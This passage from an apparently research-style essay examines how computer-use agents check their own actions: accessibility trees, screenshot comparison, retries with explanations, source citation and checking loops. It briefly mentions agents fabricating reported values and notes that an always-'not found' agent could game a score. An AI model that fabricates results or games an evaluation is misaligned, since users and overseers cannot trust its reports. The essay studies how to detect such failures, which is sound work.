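The accessibility tools added almost three points. They also let the model find and click elements by reference, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from the record of changes. Removing the screenshots didn't measurably lower the score. But the model could still use code, and many OSWorld tasks involve files that code can edit directly, so this result doesn't show that screenshots are useless.

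The accessibility tree can also miss changes. In one run, GPT-5.4 typed "Square" into a field in the image editor GIMP, but the tree didn't include the new value. A screenshot showed that the typing had worked, and the model then used the tree again to click OK.

A model may not use a check that is available to it. HCU has a command that tests whether the tree is in an expected state. GPT-5.4 used this command in 2 of 1,083 runs without the written guide and in 290 with it.

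On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, HCU with GPT-6 Astra scored 72.4% with partial credit, compared with 68.8% for CUA Driver, and took about 38 minutes per task instead of 48. HCU fully completed 32.4% of tasks and CUA Driver 31.5%, a difference of one task in 108. Better feedback seems to have helped the agent get further and work faster, but it rarely turned an incomplete task into a finished one.

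### Does the model repeat its own mistakes?

The main objection to self-checking is that the model judges the result with the same visual perception that caused the error. Two findings give this some support. On Desktop-Delta Bench, even the best models often put screenshots in the wrong order, and wrong self-checks caused 61 of the 223 failed runs that Ma and colleagues examined.

The objection is only partly right. With the same model, their improved check reduced the number of failures caused by wrong checks to 27 of 199 and raised the share of correct verdicts from 80.4% to 87.5%, but the model still misjudged one action in eight.

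Failures in which the model misidentified what had changed fell from 43 to 14, while failures in which it identified the changes correctly but misjudged them fell only from 18 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent had to save a picture as "export.jpg" but mistyped the name. The model saw that the result was "export.jpg.jpg" and decided that the extra ending was harmless.

A written description can be worse evidence than a screenshot. When Ma and colleagues had the model judge each action from its own description of the changes, without the screenshots, the success rate was 34.3%, compared with 37.9% for the ordinary check. The description came from the same model, so it could repeat that model's mistakes and omissions. HCU's record comes from the application, so it doesn't depend on the model reading the screen correctly.

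The value of a check depends on how often it repeats the original error. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of the numbers it copies. If the check repeats half of those misreadings, 5% of the numbers will be wrong and undetected. If an independent check misses only a tenth of the misreadings, 1% of the numbers will be. The agents that Artificial Analysis tested seem closer to the first case, because a large share of several models' losses came from items they got wrong every time.

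An agent can check a result without relying on the screen when the computer also stores that result somewhere else. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) lets the agent use code to read cell values, fonts and number formats directly from a saved file. *EchoPath* treats a newly completed download as evidence that a step made progress. A message such as "Saved" is weaker evidence than either, because it doesn't show whether the file has the right contents.

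A check that doesn't depend on the model reading the screenshot correctly can still run before the page has finished loading. If the agent reads the accessibility tree one second after the search, the tree may contain the same three fares as the screenshot. Both will then show €189 as the lowest fare, even though a cheaper flight is about to appear.

### How much would a perfect verdict help?

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much better signal than any of these checks. They used OSWorld's own scoring to identify failures and let agents retry tasks up to five times. In one version, the agent got no explanation of what was wrong. In the other, a model playing the user explained how the result differed from what the task required.

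| Model | Success without retries | Retries without an explanation | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Claude gained only three points from up to five retries without an explanation. This suggests detecting a failure is often not enough, because the agent also has to know what to change. An agent in everyday use has no access to a benchmark's scoring, so its own checks would probably help less than these retries did.

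Some of the benefit of the explanations came from resolving unclear instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to make the requirements explicit, GPT-5 succeeded 68.1% of the time without retries. With the original wording, it exceeded that rate only when it retried with an explanation. Comparing screenshots can't catch a misunderstood instruction, because the agent may have done exactly what it meant to do.

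### Before the answer: where does each claim come from?

Developers could also require an agent to cite a source for every claim in its report. In the fare example, the answer would include the price, the screenshot that shows it and the exact text on the screen. If the agent had no such evidence, it could answer "not found". A second model would need to check only the cited screenshot to discover that €149 isn't there, whereas the Universal Verifier searches the whole run. If the harness had saved the page's text, an ordinary text search would be enough.

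This would catch fabrications and some copying errors, but not every wrong answer. An agent that reported €189 as the cheapest fare could cite the screenshot from 1 second, which does show that fare. To support "cheapest", it would also need evidence that the list was complete and either sorted by price or read to the end.

The instructions that Wang and colleagues gave their agents contain a related idea. They match each kind of result with the evidence the agent needs before it can stop:

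| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A file | The contents of the saved file |
| An exact value in an application | The value read back from the application |
| A layout or an image | A full-size screenshot |
| A changed setting | The setting after the agent reads it again |
| A change on a website | The page after reloading |

The instructions also state that "accepted input is not evidence", so sending a click to the Save button doesn't prove that the file was saved. But agents using HCU and CUA Driver received the same basic instructions, so comparing them can't show whether this list helped. The list covers the work an agent has done but doesn't require a source for each sentence in its report.

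Guo and colleagues came closer to testing honest answers by instructing agents to report problems, but they didn't include a "not found" option, and their agents worked with files and tools. So neither study shows how much asking for sources or offering a "not found" option would reduce fabrication by a screenshot-based agent.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same finished trajectories with three answer formats: a price only, a price or "not found", and a price with its source or "not found". They would have to count unnecessary "not found" answers as well as unsupported prices, because otherwise an agent that always replied "not found" would get a perfect score.

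### What checking costs

Comparing screens with a program is cheap. Asking a model to think about every action costs more:

| Check | Added time per step | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's screen comparison | Less than 0.1 s | Not reported |
| Jiang and colleagues' page monitor | Less than 0.05 s | Not reported |
| Ma and colleagues' three-step check, on OSWorld | 31% | 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues' predictions, 3-billion-parameter model | 75% | 26% |

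Checks add less time per task than per step because better checks save some steps. In Ma and colleagues' OSWorld tests, agents needed 11.5% fewer steps, which offset about half of the extra time. The check also increased token use per task by 14.9%.

Xu estimates that using a model to check the screen just before a click would add about 5 seconds, nearly doubling the delay. The screen could change again during those 5 seconds, so the check would recreate the problem it was meant to solve. A fast program is better suited to this check.

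The harness normally takes a new screenshot after an action anyway. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* waits briefly for the window to settle and returns the image with the action's result, so the model doesn't need an extra turn to request it. A check then adds only the model's reasoning about the image. A developer could save the most careful checks for steps that are hard to undo, such as paying, sending a message or deleting a file, and for the screen that supplies the answer.

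### When checking becomes a loop

An agent that wrongly classifies an action as failed may repeat it indefinitely. In Ma and colleagues' "H2O" example, the checking model repeatedly failed to detect the text cursor, so the agent clicked the same spot four times and never completed the task. With the improved check, the agent detected the cursor and finished in three actions.

Real failures can cause loops too. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 1,265 runs on phones in which 72.3% of failures came from repeating ineffective actions until time ran out. In their own test with an unchanged screen, OS-Atlas-7B repeated the failed action in 43.3% of cases. GPT-5.1 repeated itself least but still rarely recovered by choosing a correct next step.

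An agent can also get stuck checking. In a post on Google's AI developer forum, *Browser_subagent getting stuck in a screenshot loop on static pages*, a user describes a browser agent that kept taking screenshots of an unchanged page until it ran out of tokens or time. One user's report doesn't establish how common the problem is, but it does show a risk of telling an agent to keep checking until it sees a change, because a page that has finished loading may never change again.

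A harness could limit these loops by counting identical screenshots. After the first repeat, it could let the model wait longer in case the page is slow. If the next screenshot is also the same, it could tell the model to try a different approach or report that it is stuck. The limit would have to depend on the task, since a large upload can leave the screen unchanged for minutes.

Repeating an action can do harm. A second click on a checkbox reverses the first, and a second click on Book may buy another ticket. HCU therefore distinguishes actions known not to have been sent, which the agent can safely retry, from those that may have taken effect. Before retrying an action that may have taken effect, the agent should look for evidence that it worked, such as a booking confirmation or an updated list of trips.
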